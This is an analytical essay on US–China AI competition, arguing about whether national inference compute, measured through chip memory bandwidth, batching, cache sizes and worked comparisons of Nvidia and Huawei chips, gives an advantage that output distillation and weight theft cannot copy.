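# National Capacity to Run AI Systems as an Advantage That Output Distillation Cannot Copy

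## Why a copied model still needs chips to run

In output distillation, a developer copies a stronger AI model without obtaining the model itself, by collecting its answers and training a new model on them. Companies can use it to reproduce much of what a rival's model does, faster and more cheaply than by developing the same abilities alone, which makes a lead in model quality hard to keep. Some analysts of the competition between the United States and China argue that the lasting advantage is instead the number of AI systems a country can run at once. Running them takes specialised chips, which distillation does not provide. The United States has many more of these chips than China, so on this view it could run many more AI systems even if the two countries' models were equally good.

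### Training a model and running it

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine what text it produces in response to other text. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. The developer first trains the model on enormous quantities of text, adjusting the weights until it predicts well what comes next, and then trains it further on worked solutions and problems with checkable answers. Using the finished model is called inference. The model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text often shorter than a word. Producing each token takes compute, which means the processing capacity of AI chips or the amount of it that a task uses. This is why many AI companies charge by the token.

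Anyone who has a model's weights can duplicate them like any other file, so one training run can supply any number of copies. Each running copy, working on its own tasks, is an instance, and hardware limits how many instances can run. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe the compute that a deployment needs as essentially a product of the model's size and design and the number of instances running. They also point out that two companies can use the same weights at once without interfering with each other, but any work one company runs on a chip leaves less of that chip's capacity for others.

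Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Sastry and colleagues estimated that one copy needed perhaps a few dozen chips in early 2024, but the compute adds up across many copies. In the estimates they collected, Amazon's cloud business attributed 90% of its workload to inference and Nvidia gave a figure of 80 to 90%, while Google attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021 to inference. These figures are old for this field, and the shares may well have changed since. But they show that, for large operators, running models was already a larger share of the work than training them before the current generation of systems.

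A country can have enough chips to train an excellent model but too few to run it for everyone who wants to use it. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, a 2025 commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, compares chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still build a flagship product, but not many units of it.

### How output distillation works

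The copier first writes prompts and sends them in bulk to the stronger model, called the teacher, usually through the paid interface that AI companies offer to programmers. It chooses prompts that suit the skills it wants to copy, so a copier that wants a better programming model will ask programming questions. The chips that compute the answers belong to whoever hosts the teacher.

Next, the copier stores each answer with the prompt that produced it. An answer can be a piece of code, a step-by-step solution, or a grade. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes copiers who have the teacher grade another model's attempts and then use the grades as a training signal.

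The last step is to train the copier's own model, the student, on this collection. *SODA* (2026), a technical paper on distillation methods, gives the standard procedure in one line. Write x for a prompt, y for the teacher's answer to it, and q(y | x) for the probability that the student assigns to that answer when it sees that prompt. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

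L = −E[log q(y | x)]

E is the average over all the stored pairs. L is large when the student assigns low probability to the teacher's answers, and it shrinks as that probability rises. The formula does not include the teacher's weights. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this "black-box" setting with white-box distillation, in which the developer also matches the student to the teacher's internal states or to the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. White-box methods require access to the teacher's internals, which companies that sell answers from closed models do not normally give.

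The student model is a copy only in a loose sense. It keeps its own design and weights, may be much smaller than the teacher, and resembles the teacher mainly in the areas that the prompts covered. Distillation is also a routine technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, and it accuses three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to distil Anthropic's Claude models.

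Distillation requires chips even before the student model goes into service, because the copier needs a student worth training and then has to train it. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, supposes that a company with little compute could work out how to reimplement a closed model's innovations on the day of release. The company would still need a new training run of perhaps three months, during which its richer rivals would move on. Anthropic likewise holds that extraction at scale requires advanced chips. It has an interest in this claim, since it sells the models in question and supports export controls on chips, but the method itself does require some chips. It is less clear how many chips the training takes, and that number is separate from how many the student needs once people start to use it.

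### Stolen weights, open weights and borrowed chips

Two other routes give the copier the original model instead of an imitation. One is stealing the weights, which lets the thief skip training altogether. Andrew Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US government commission on relations with China, lists what China might want to steal: the weights, the algorithms and know-how for training, and the chips that models run on. These are separate items because a thief who has the weights still lacks the chips. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which China steals both finished weights and algorithmic secrets but stays three to six months behind through 2028 because it has too little compute. This forecast is about the race to build better models, so it supports the general point about theft more than any particular claim about running them.

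The legal way to copy a model is to download an open-weight one, whose developer has published the weights. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that many Chinese firms release their models this way, free for developers anywhere to adapt and run on their own infrastructure, while most of the top American models remain closed. An American company can take a good Chinese model and run it on American chips without distilling anything. Publishing the weights can also spread the work of running a model across many small hardware owners, but together they still need enough chips to do all the computing.

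A copied model still needs chips, but it may need only a few. Lawfare reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek, in addition to its R1 model, had released small distilled versions that ran on a reasonably good consumer laptop. A follower that accepts a smaller and usually weaker model can run many more instances on the same hardware. But the leader can shrink its own models too, and if both sides do so equally well, the ratio between their numbers of instances stays roughly the same.

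A copier that doesn't own enough chips can rent them from a cloud provider, possibly in another country, or keep buying answers from the leader's model instead of copying it. Either option works only while the owner of the chips allows it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that a country cannot stockpile AI capabilities, and that a foreign provider might throttle or cut access in a crisis, when the country needed it most. A copier with a stolen or distilled model no longer needs the leader's permission to use the model, but if it rents chips, it still depends on their owner.

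### The argument in four claims

Here, the leader is the country with more compute and the follower is the one with less, regardless of how good their models are. The compute gap is the ratio of the leader's usable compute to the follower's. Deployment scale is the number of model instances a country can keep running at a stated speed and with a stated amount of reasoning per task. The case for running capacity as a lasting advantage depends on four claims.

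1. Output distillation transfers a model's ability but not the capacity to run it.
2. The compute gap is large and will last.
3. More instances yield more useful work.
4. That extra work keeps the follower strategically behind.

RAND suggests thinking of AI systems as "virtual employees" whose number depends on compute. It reasons that, with roughly ten times China's compute, the United States can run proportionally more of them, and that this advantage compounds as the extra work feeds economic growth and innovation. The idea still had supporters in August 2026, when the newsletter Faster, Please! presented Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as an analyst who looks beyond the models to the role of compute in the global balance of power.

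Some of the claims are much more certain than others. Claim 1's point about capacity is true almost by definition, since a file of answers contains no chips. The open question in that claim is how much of the original model's ability the copy gains. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April 2026 that foreign copiers do not replicate the full capabilities of American systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

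Claim 2 combines a measurement of the gap between the United States and China with a forecast that the gap will last long enough. Published figures for the gap range from about fivefold, the AI Futures Project's estimate for 2024, to elevenfold, which Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites for a future in which Washington tightens its restrictions. Whether the gap lasts long enough depends on when the decisive advances in AI come. The AI Futures Project expected the two countries' shares of the world's advanced chips to hold through 2027, but thought that China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of American export controls stayed mediocre. It conceded that China would be in a strong position if those advances came only then.

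Claim 3 moves the argument from the number of instances to the value of what they do. Ten times the chips may well run ten times the instances, but those instances won't necessarily do ten times as much good. Sastry and colleagues expect wider deployment to bring more impact, but they warn in a footnote that the relationship is not simply linear because some uses matter far more than others. A follower that reserves its instances for its most valuable tasks might get well over a tenth of the leader's value from a tenth as many instances.

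In Claim 4, the most ambitious, Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that countries which do not deploy AI at scale risk losing economic output, institutional capacity and geopolitical leverage relative to those that do. That is plausible for a country with hardly any compute. But China, with 14% of the world's advanced AI computing clusters by the estimate they use for 2025, would still be deploying at scale in the ordinary sense. For the claim to apply to China, it must also be true that having less compute than the leader harms even a country that has a lot. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan granted that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything depended on compute and the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Much of the disagreement is over whether everything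 does depend on those two things.

### Equal models as an assumption

The argument assumes that leader and follower have equally good models, which is not the case in late 2026. RAND expected China to match American model capabilities during 2025, whereas Just Security put Chinese models about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. The assumption is still useful because it isolates the effect of having more chips. If the leader also had the better model, it would be hard to tell which advantage produced its successes. But the assumption leaves out the possibility that a weaker model fails at a hard task however many instances attempt it, in which case quality and quantity are not interchangeable.

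Discussions of who is ahead in AI often fail to separate the best model a country has, the number of instances it can run, and how widely its economy uses them. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a similar distinction between models, compute and applications. Even the RAND commentary blurs this distinction by describing America's advantage as the capacity to "deploy and integrate" AI. Deployment at scale needs chips, while integration also depends on whether hospitals, factories and ministries change how they work. The number of instances a country can run depends on both how many chips it has and how it divides them among serving users, training new models and running experiments.

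A country can trail in models and chips and still deploy AI faster than its rival. Anthropic ranks model intelligence as the most important front of the competition and treats compute as an input to every front. Yet it also describes a 2028 scenario in which China gains ground with slightly inferior models and a weak chip industry, because its government pushes AI into the economy and the armed forces faster than the United States does.

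## How a stock of chips becomes a number of running AI systems

Analysts usually compare national chip stocks by arithmetic speed, which is a fair guide to how fast the chips can train a model but a worse guide to how many instances they can run. Running a model also requires moving large amounts of data between memory and processor, and in many kinds of work this takes up most of a chip's time. The newest Chinese chips lag American ones much less in memory than in arithmetic, so the compute gap looks smaller when analysts compare memory.

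### Reading the input and writing the output

A model answers a request in two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill, it reads the input. All the input tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of them together, fetching each weight from memory once and using it for every token in the prompt. Arithmetic speed normally limits this stage. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to fetch the weights again for every new token and does only a couple of operations with each weight, so the usual limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from the chip's memory to its processor.

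Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, compare prefill to training and note that no major AI chip had yet been designed solely for running language models. Chips' arithmetic speed has also grown faster than their bandwidth. By one measure, Nvidia's chips improved 80-fold in arithmetic speed between 2012 and 2022, but only 17-fold in bandwidth. Much of a modern chip's arithmetic capacity therefore goes unused during decode. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, an essay calling for tighter export controls, estimates that chips typically use about 10% of that capacity when a model generates tokens, compared with 30 to 50% in training.

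### Many conversations on one chip

Providers recover some of the idle arithmetic by batching, which means running many conversations through the model together so that they share each fetch of the weights. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the simplest version of the trade-off, for a model on a single chip with short conversations:

time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

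N is the number of parameters (individual weights), and p is the number of bytes each one occupies. B is the memory bandwidth, C is the number of operations the chip does per second, and b is the number of conversations in the batch. The left-hand term is the time to read the weights, and the right-hand term is the time to do the arithmetic. A chip can do both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

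Adding a conversation to a batch takes almost no extra time as long as the chip spends longer reading the model's weights from memory than doing the arithmetic. The two times are equal when b = p × C ÷ (2 × B), where b is the number of conversations, p is the bytes per weight, C is the chip's operations per second, and B is the bytes it can read per second. Beyond that point, a bigger batch makes everyone wait longer without increasing total output. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) puts the break-even point at about 148 conversations for 4-bit weights on an Nvidia H100. Measurements also show the benefit of larger batches. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) reports that an earlier team cut its costs 2.6-fold by going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 on Nvidia's A800 chips.

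Long conversations reduce the benefit of batching. As a model works, it stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, to avoid recomputing them. Each conversation normally has its own store, called the key-value cache. Erdil calculates that in Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, each token takes about 360 kilobytes. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 36 gigabytes (GB), and the chips have to read all of it for every token they write. With more than seven such conversations in the batch, reading the caches takes longer than reading the model's 244 GB of weights. Each additional conversation adds another cache to read, so larger batches no longer help much. Erdil concludes that long-context decode with conventional attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, is limited by bandwidth at any batch size.

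The caches also take up memory, and once they fill it, the chip can't handle another conversation even if it has unused bandwidth and computing capacity.

A provider must also choose between speed for each user and total output. Erdil's model gives a top speed of 122 tokens per second for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 48 H100s serving a single conversation. In the setup that best fits what customers seem willing to pay for, 8 H100s serve 58 conversations at 61 tokens per second each. Output per chip is about 2.5 tokens per second in the fast setup and about 440 in the slower one, so doubling the speed for each user cuts it by more than 99%. Most providers stay well away from this extreme.

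His model also qualifies the rule that bandwidth limits decoding speed. When a provider spreads a model over many chips to make short conversations as fast as possible, the chips spend most of their time waiting for each other's results, and doubling the bandwidth cuts the time per token by only about 20%. The rule holds best for long conversations and for providers that value low cost over speed.

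### From chips to instances

The conversion from chips to instances is a simple formula:

instances = chips × utilisation × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per instance

Utilisation here is the share of the chips' attainable output that they deliver, averaged over idle hours, breakdowns and uneven demand. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) gives figures for a DeepSeek model running on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Each chip contains two pieces of silicon, and each piece served 60 conversations at once, producing a token every 50 milliseconds in each conversation. Each chip therefore ran 120 instances at 20 tokens per second, or 2,400 tokens per second in total. A thousand such chips at 50% utilisation would run 60,000 instances.

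The figure of 120 does not carry over to other work. The conversations in that test were about 3,000 tokens long, and far fewer would fit at 100,000 tokens. Requiring 40 tokens per second would cut the number by more than half, because the batch has to shrink to reach that speed and the chip's total output shrinks with it. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) makes the general point that the cost of a token depends on the stage of work, the length of the text, the batch, the cache and the bandwidth.

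Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so a given stock of chips can run fewer instances at the same rate of work. Suppose each instance must finish one task per minute. If a task takes 1,500 tokens, the instance must generate 25 tokens per second. If the model reasons at length and uses 15,000 tokens, the instance must generate 250 tokens per second, and the same chips can support at most a tenth as many instances. That speed is also above the maximum that Erdil calculates on H100s for any of five large models. If the provider instead kept the speed at 25 tokens per second and let each task take ten minutes, the number of instances would hardly change, but each would finish a tenth as many tasks. Longer reasoning also enlarges the cache, so fewer conversations fit in memory.

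*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that reasoning will shift the overall workload further towards decode, where bandwidth matters most. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the price of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so a task that needs long, expensive reasoning today may need much less later.

### A worked comparison of two chips

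This idealised example, which is the author's own, compares Nvidia's B300 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which Huawei plans to ship in the last quarter of 2026. Epoch AI gives their peak speeds in 4-bit arithmetic as 13.5 and 2 PFLOPS, where one PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast on this measure, but its memory bandwidth is only twice as high, at 8 terabytes per second (TB/s) against 4.

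Each chip runs a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, with 100 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, the weights take 50 GB. The cache takes 180 KB per token, half of Erdil's figure for Mistral Large 2, assuming the provider stores it at 8 bits instead of 16. Each conversation is 100,000 tokens long, so its cache takes 18 GB. The 950DT has 144 GB of memory, enough for the weights and five conversations.

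To write one token in each of the five conversations, a chip reads 50 GB of weights and 90 GB of cache. That takes 35 milliseconds on Huawei's 950DT and 17.5 on Nvidia's B300. The same step requires about 3 trillion arithmetic operations, including attention over the cached text. At peak speed, these take less than 2 milliseconds on the 950DT and about a quarter of a millisecond on the B300. Both chips spend nearly all their time reading memory, so the B300's faster arithmetic has almost no effect on how quickly it writes tokens.

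The B300 may also have room for more conversations. With 288 GB of memory, which the example assumes, it would hold 13.

| | Nvidia B300 | Ascend 950DT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic | 13.5 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 6.75 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 2 |
| Total output with five conversations | 286 tokens/s | 143 tokens/s | 2 |
| Conversations that fill the memory | 13 | 5 | 2.6 |
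| Speed of each conversation when full | 28 tokens/s | 29 tokens/s | about 1 |

So one B300 runs as many instances as 2.6 Huawei chips, at nearly the same speed per instance. Providers usually connect several chips and split one copy of the weights across them, which leaves more space for caches. With eight chips of each kind and no connection delay, the numbers become 125 and 61 conversations, and the gap returns to about twofold.

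These ratios depend on several assumptions. Huawei also lists a 96 GB version of the 950DT with the same bandwidth, and Epoch AI assumes that the units shipping in 2026 will be that version. Eight of them would hold only 39 conversations, a ratio of 3.2, although each conversation would run faster.

Shortening the conversations makes more difference. If they are so short that the caches hardly matter, the break-even batch by Erdil's formula is 125 conversations on the 950DT and about 420 on the B300. A provider with enough users to exceed both batch sizes would be limited by arithmetic on both chips, and the full 6.75-fold gap would return. The gap also returns during prefill, where reading 100,000 tokens of new input takes at least 1.5 seconds on the B300 and 10 seconds on the 950DT, counting only the arithmetic on the weights.

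The example also reflects only one point in time. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, has a bandwidth of 22 TB/s according to Epoch AI, 5.5 times that of Huawei's 950DT. The Huawei chip compares better on price than on speed, since Epoch AI's rough figures of $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for a 950DT would give those two chips equal bandwidth per dollar.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many leading open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their weights into groups called experts and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, choosing 8 of 256 experts in a layer. This reduces arithmetic but not memory, because the chips have to hold every expert in case a token is routed to it.

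Batching also becomes harder because different conversations need different experts. The chips soon have to read nearly all the experts, while each expert handles only a few tokens. Yuan and Long calculate that an H100 needs 148 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy with a dense model, but about 4,700 with R1. A standard server with eight H100s can't hold that many conversations. They estimate that such a server gives sixteen users 17 tokens per second each, or about 34 tokens per second per chip. On a cluster of 96 chips with the experts spread among them, each chip produced 2,787 tokens per second.

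Their paper promotes a rival chip aimed at small buyers, so they had reason to choose a case that makes the eight-chip server look bad. But the underlying point is sound, so the same chips can run far more instances when a provider connects them well and has enough users. Somala regards China's scattered computing centres as well suited to running models, since this work can be split among small clusters. For large mixture-of-experts models, that is true only if the clusters are not too small. A cluster of a few hundred chips is big enough, but separate eight-chip servers would waste most of their capacity.

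Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, designed for this kind of work, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in one fast network. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second when running R1 in decode, the stage when a model writes its output. DeepSeek had published a figure of 1,850 for Nvidia's H800, a chip made to meet earlier American export limits. The Huawei result comes from a test of the paper's own serving software, using conversations of only about 4,000 tokens, but it is still direct evidence that Chinese chips can match an Nvidia chip from a few years earlier in decode.

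DeepSeek's models also compress the cache, using a method called multi-head latent attention. Erdil puts the cache of its V3 model at about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth of Mistral's, but using the compressed cache takes several times as much arithmetic. He finds that arithmetic often becomes the limit at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. Somala disagrees, saying that memory still limits very long contexts even with this method. Erdil's conclusion is better supported, because he derives it from the operations and bytes that each token requires. If he is right, compression lets Huawei's chips run more instances but helps Nvidia's chips more, so the gap for such models would be wider than the twofold to 2.6-fold gap in the example.

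### Agents that read much more than they write

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as running a program or opening a file, and decides after each one what to do next. At each step the model receives the whole history again, so the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, as *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) explains. In practice the cache removes most of the arithmetic this input would require, because the model only has to read the stored results for history it has already processed. Agents therefore depend less on chips with high arithmetic throughput than the growth in input suggests.

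*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In the median step, the model drew on 119,000 tokens from the cache, read 875 new ones and wrote 214. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that total input was 54 to 560 times as large as output, but new input was only 1.5 to 7.3 times as large. As a result, it reports, prefill takes a small fraction of the model's running time. So although agents read much more than they write, most of this work still depends on memory.

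New input still takes significant chip time, however. Across the TraceLab data, the models processed about 12.5 new input tokens for each token they wrote, partly because providers delete a cache when the user stays away too long and must then rebuild it. Adding that amount of prefill to the worked example, at peak arithmetic speed, raises the chip time per output token from 7 to about 11 milliseconds on a full 950DT and from 2.7 to 3.3 milliseconds on the B300. The gap between the chips grows from 2.6-fold to 3.3-fold, which is still about half of their gap in arithmetic speed.

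Huawei reduces this problem by making a second version of the chip, the 950PR, with the same processor but only 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth. Epoch AI describes it as a chip for prefill, which lets Huawei keep its scarce high-bandwidth memory for decode.

Agents also make instances harder to count because they don't write all the time. An agent waiting for a program to finish needs almost no bandwidth or arithmetic, though its cache still takes up memory. Zhu and colleagues found that only 4% of calls to programs lasted longer than a minute, but these made up 85% of the total time spent on calls. If a provider can move the waiting agents' caches to cheaper memory, it can run more agents than a calculation based on their writing speed would give. The median speeds in the data, 47 tokens per second for Claude and 34 for Codex, are useful in the formula's denominator but will overstate what an agent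 needs over a whole day.

### Electricity and software

The formula should count only chips that have power. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares Huawei's 384-chip system with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The Huawei system had 2.1 times the memory bandwidth and nearly twice the arithmetic speed, but it drew 4.1 times the power. It used 1.9 times as much electricity per unit of bandwidth and 2.5 times as much per unit of arithmetic, so Huawei's disadvantage is again smaller in memory than in arithmetic.

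How much this reduces the number of instances depends on what is scarce. Patel and colleagues argue that China has plenty of electricity but too few chips. If so, inefficient chips raise its electricity bills but leave few chips idle. In a country short of power, some chips might wait for a grid connection, and these would count towards the national stock while running no instances. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) points out that even a connected chip wastes some power during decode, because its idle arithmetic units still draw current.

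Software can matter more than either. Epoch AI cites tests on a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips in which each user received about 35 tokens per second. Each chip produced 1,920 tokens per second with one set of serving software and 9,228 with another, so the same hardware could run almost five times as many instances.

Epoch AI judges Huawei's programming software, CANN, to be years behind Nvidia's CUDA, so Huawei's chips probably fall further short of their specifications than Nvidia's do. In the worked example, if the B300 reached 75% of its peak bandwidth and the 950DT only 50%, the gap would rise from 2.6-fold to 3.9-fold. Those percentages are illustrative, since no one has published comparable measurements for the 950DT. The CloudMatrix results suggest that Huawei can do well on a popular model after a great deal of tuning, but they provide little evidence of how its chips perform with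 a new model or when run by a company without that expertise.

### What a count of H100-equivalents leaves out

Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Huawei's 950DT counts as about half an H100 on this scale, although its memory is larger and slightly faster. In the worked example, 950DTs have more capacity than the same number of H100s. Eight H100s would hold 32 of the long conversations and write about 1,350 tokens per second in total, while eight 950DTs would hold 61 and write about 1,700.

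Nvidia has already sold a chip that shows the same effect, the H20. To comply with American export rules, Nvidia designed it for China with much weaker arithmetic than the H100, but gave it more memory and higher bandwidth. Somala reports that the H20's peak output when running models was 20% higher than the H100's.

Epoch AI describes H100-equivalents as an on-paper comparison that omits memory, networks, software and the kind of work the chips do. A country's total is a reasonable guide to how much training its chips could support, how fast they could read new input, and how many short conversations they could serve in very large batches. The total alone does not give the number of instances the chips could run, because that also depends on the model and on the length and speed of the conversations. For long conversations, the total tends to understate what Chinese chips can do.

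Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's lead over the chips Huawei could make in 2026 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory is nearly 200-fold in total arithmetic and 71-fold in total bandwidth. The gap is almost three times smaller when measured by bandwidth, but it is still very large.

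## The view that the country running more AI systems stays ahead

A country that can run more AI systems gets more work out of them. Analysts who expect that country to stay ahead say this work helps pay for the next round of chips and models and for winning new customers, which maintains the lead. Some base this view on the number of systems running. Others focus mainly on who can build the best models and treat the number of copies as a by-product.

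### Heim's factories and virtual employees

In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's R1 narrowed the gap with American models, Lennart Heim wrote the RAND commentary that compares AI systems to virtual employees. He expected China to catch up within the year, and he thought this would be little evidence of whether export controls worked. Controls on chips constrain a country's whole AI ecosystem more than they constrain any single training run. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with much less compute in total can still supply enough for one important project. The shortage instead limits how many companies work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how many users they can serve.

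His factory comparison is about costs as well as volume. A manufacturer with ten plants spreads its fixed costs over a large output and can use spare production lines to try out new products. Its smaller competitor pays more per unit and has little room to diversify.

DeepSeek fits this account fairly well. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive repeated an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips (Amodei, 2025). He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. A country can be much further behind in total chips than its best-equipped company is.

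Heim's figure for the national gap is less reliable than his reasoning. His text gives the United States roughly 10 times China's compute, but the chart beside it shows 77% against 12%, a ratio of about 6.4, and he doesn't explain the difference. Even counting the remaining 11% as American would raise the ratio only to 7.3. His argument works with either number, but the chart doesn't support his claim of a tenfold workforce.

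ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview with Heim and Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, from around the end of 2024, explains the feedback more clearly. A company short of chips might support one million users while a rival with more chips supports ten million. With fewer users, it collects less training data and earns less revenue to spend on chips for its next model. Heim also thought that American limits on high-bandwidth memory probably hurt China's ability to run models more than its ability to train them.

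He acknowledged that Chinese state subsidies can replace some of the missing revenue, which weakens this loop. Miller raised another difficulty. Renting an AI chip had reportedly been cheaper in China than in the United States, which is strange for a country short of chips. One explanation is that Chinese demand for AI was low, in which case more chips would not have brought in the missing users, at least at that time.

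### Why stealing a model might not close the gap

The AI Futures Project also puts compute at the centre, but focuses on how much of it a country concentrates in one project. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%. In its scenario, China pools two-thirds of its share, or 10% of the world total, in one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20% of the world total. The American lead is therefore fivefold between the countries but only 1.5 to 2 times between their leading projects. The group still expects the American project to stay ahead despite Chinese theft, because stolen weights don't supply the compute for developing the next model.

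Amodei's argument also covers building models. He expected that building AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He thought more efficient training would not reduce the need for chips, because companies spend the savings on training smarter models. If China could not get millions of chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, he thought a temporary lead might become durable.

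Chips matter in this argument because they determine who has the models, and Amodei does not discuss how many copies each side could run. He also considers a world in which both countries have the models, and thinks China might take the lead there by directing more talent and money to military uses. But China also has millions of chips in that world, so his example doesn't show what would happen if the two countries had equal models but unequal numbers of chips.

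Readers quickly found the missing step in Amodei's argument. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant objected that China and several other countries could steal the first such models almost immediately. Another suggested, as a charitable reading, that the thieves would probably lack the inference compute to compete. With that addition, Amodei's argument no longer depends on America having the only copy and becomes much the same as Heim's.

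How much a thief gains depends on where a model's costs fall. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a paper from the University of Oxford, writes the compute that a model uses over its lifetime roughly as follows:

total compute ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the initial training data, d is the number of questions the model answers, and I is the number of tokens it generates for each answer. Post-training is the further training that follows the initial training. Ord's rough values for a model of GPT-4's class are a trillion parameters, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. With these values, answering questions uses more compute than the initial training after ten billion answers. If each answer instead takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, this happens after only 100 million answers.

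Someone who steals a model avoids both training costs but still has to pay to run it. Theft therefore saves a smaller share of the total cost when the model's ability comes from long reasoning at the time of use. The same is true of downloading an open-weight model.

Ord was considering how much a new model would affect the world on its first day. If developers improve models by using a hundred times more inference compute per task, the chips that trained a model can handle only 1% as many tasks when it is finished. He doesn't apply this to competition between countries. Using more compute per task could leave the follower with too few instances for its needs while the leader still had enough, even though the ratio between their numbers of instances would stay the same.

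His paper also implies that the country with more chips could get better work from its AI, as well as more of it. As a rule of thumb, Ord treats a tenfold increase in inference compute as equivalent to about a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in initial training compute. Even if two countries had identical weights, the one with more chips could let the model think for longer. This helps most when someone can check the answer or the work takes many steps, and with many methods, results stop improving beyond a certain amount of reasoning.

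The argument weakens if developers can build the benefits of long reasoning into the model itself. Ord describes a cycle in which a model reasons at length, a new model learns to give the resulting answers directly, and the process repeats. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Its final network had an estimated rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055 without any search, which was roughly the level of a human professional. The network had learned much of the skill, but much of the program's strength still came from computation during play. Ord was unsure whether the cycle would work for language models. To the extent that it does, a stolen model needs less computation to reach a given level of ability, and a shortage of chips matters less.

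### When a lead grows and when it only lasts

Heim, Egan and Anthropic describe the advantage as compounding or self-reinforcing, but a process can compound in both countries without changing the ratio between them. *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million to 100 million H100-equivalents over the three years to the end of 2027. If the United States kept its 75% share and China its 15%, the American stock would grow from 7.5 million to 75 million and the Chinese stock from 1.5 million to 15 million. The difference would increase tenfold, but the United States would still have five times as much as China.

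For the ratio to grow, the leader's percentage growth rate has to be higher. A simple equation shows when size alone would cause this:

dX/dt = a × X^k

Suppose a country's compute, X, grows according to dX/dt = aX^k, where dX/dt is how fast it increases and a stands for everything else that affects growth, including investment and policy. If a is the same in both countries and k is 1, they grow at the same percentage rate and the leader's proportional lead stays constant. If the leader has five times as much compute and k is 1.2, its percentage growth rate is initially 38% higher than the follower's, so its proportional lead widens. If k is 0.8, its rate is initially 28% lower and its proportional lead shrinks. The claim that a lead reinforces itself therefore requires k to be above 1, and none of these authors estimates k.

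Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies the same idea to whole economies. Countries have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years, which preserves their relative sizes. If AI made growth accelerate with size, the larger economy would extend its lead. But large trading blocs would also grow faster than small ones, and the United States has only about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could in principle trade among themselves and outgrow it. This objection is weaker for compute, because the United States starts with most of the world's chips.

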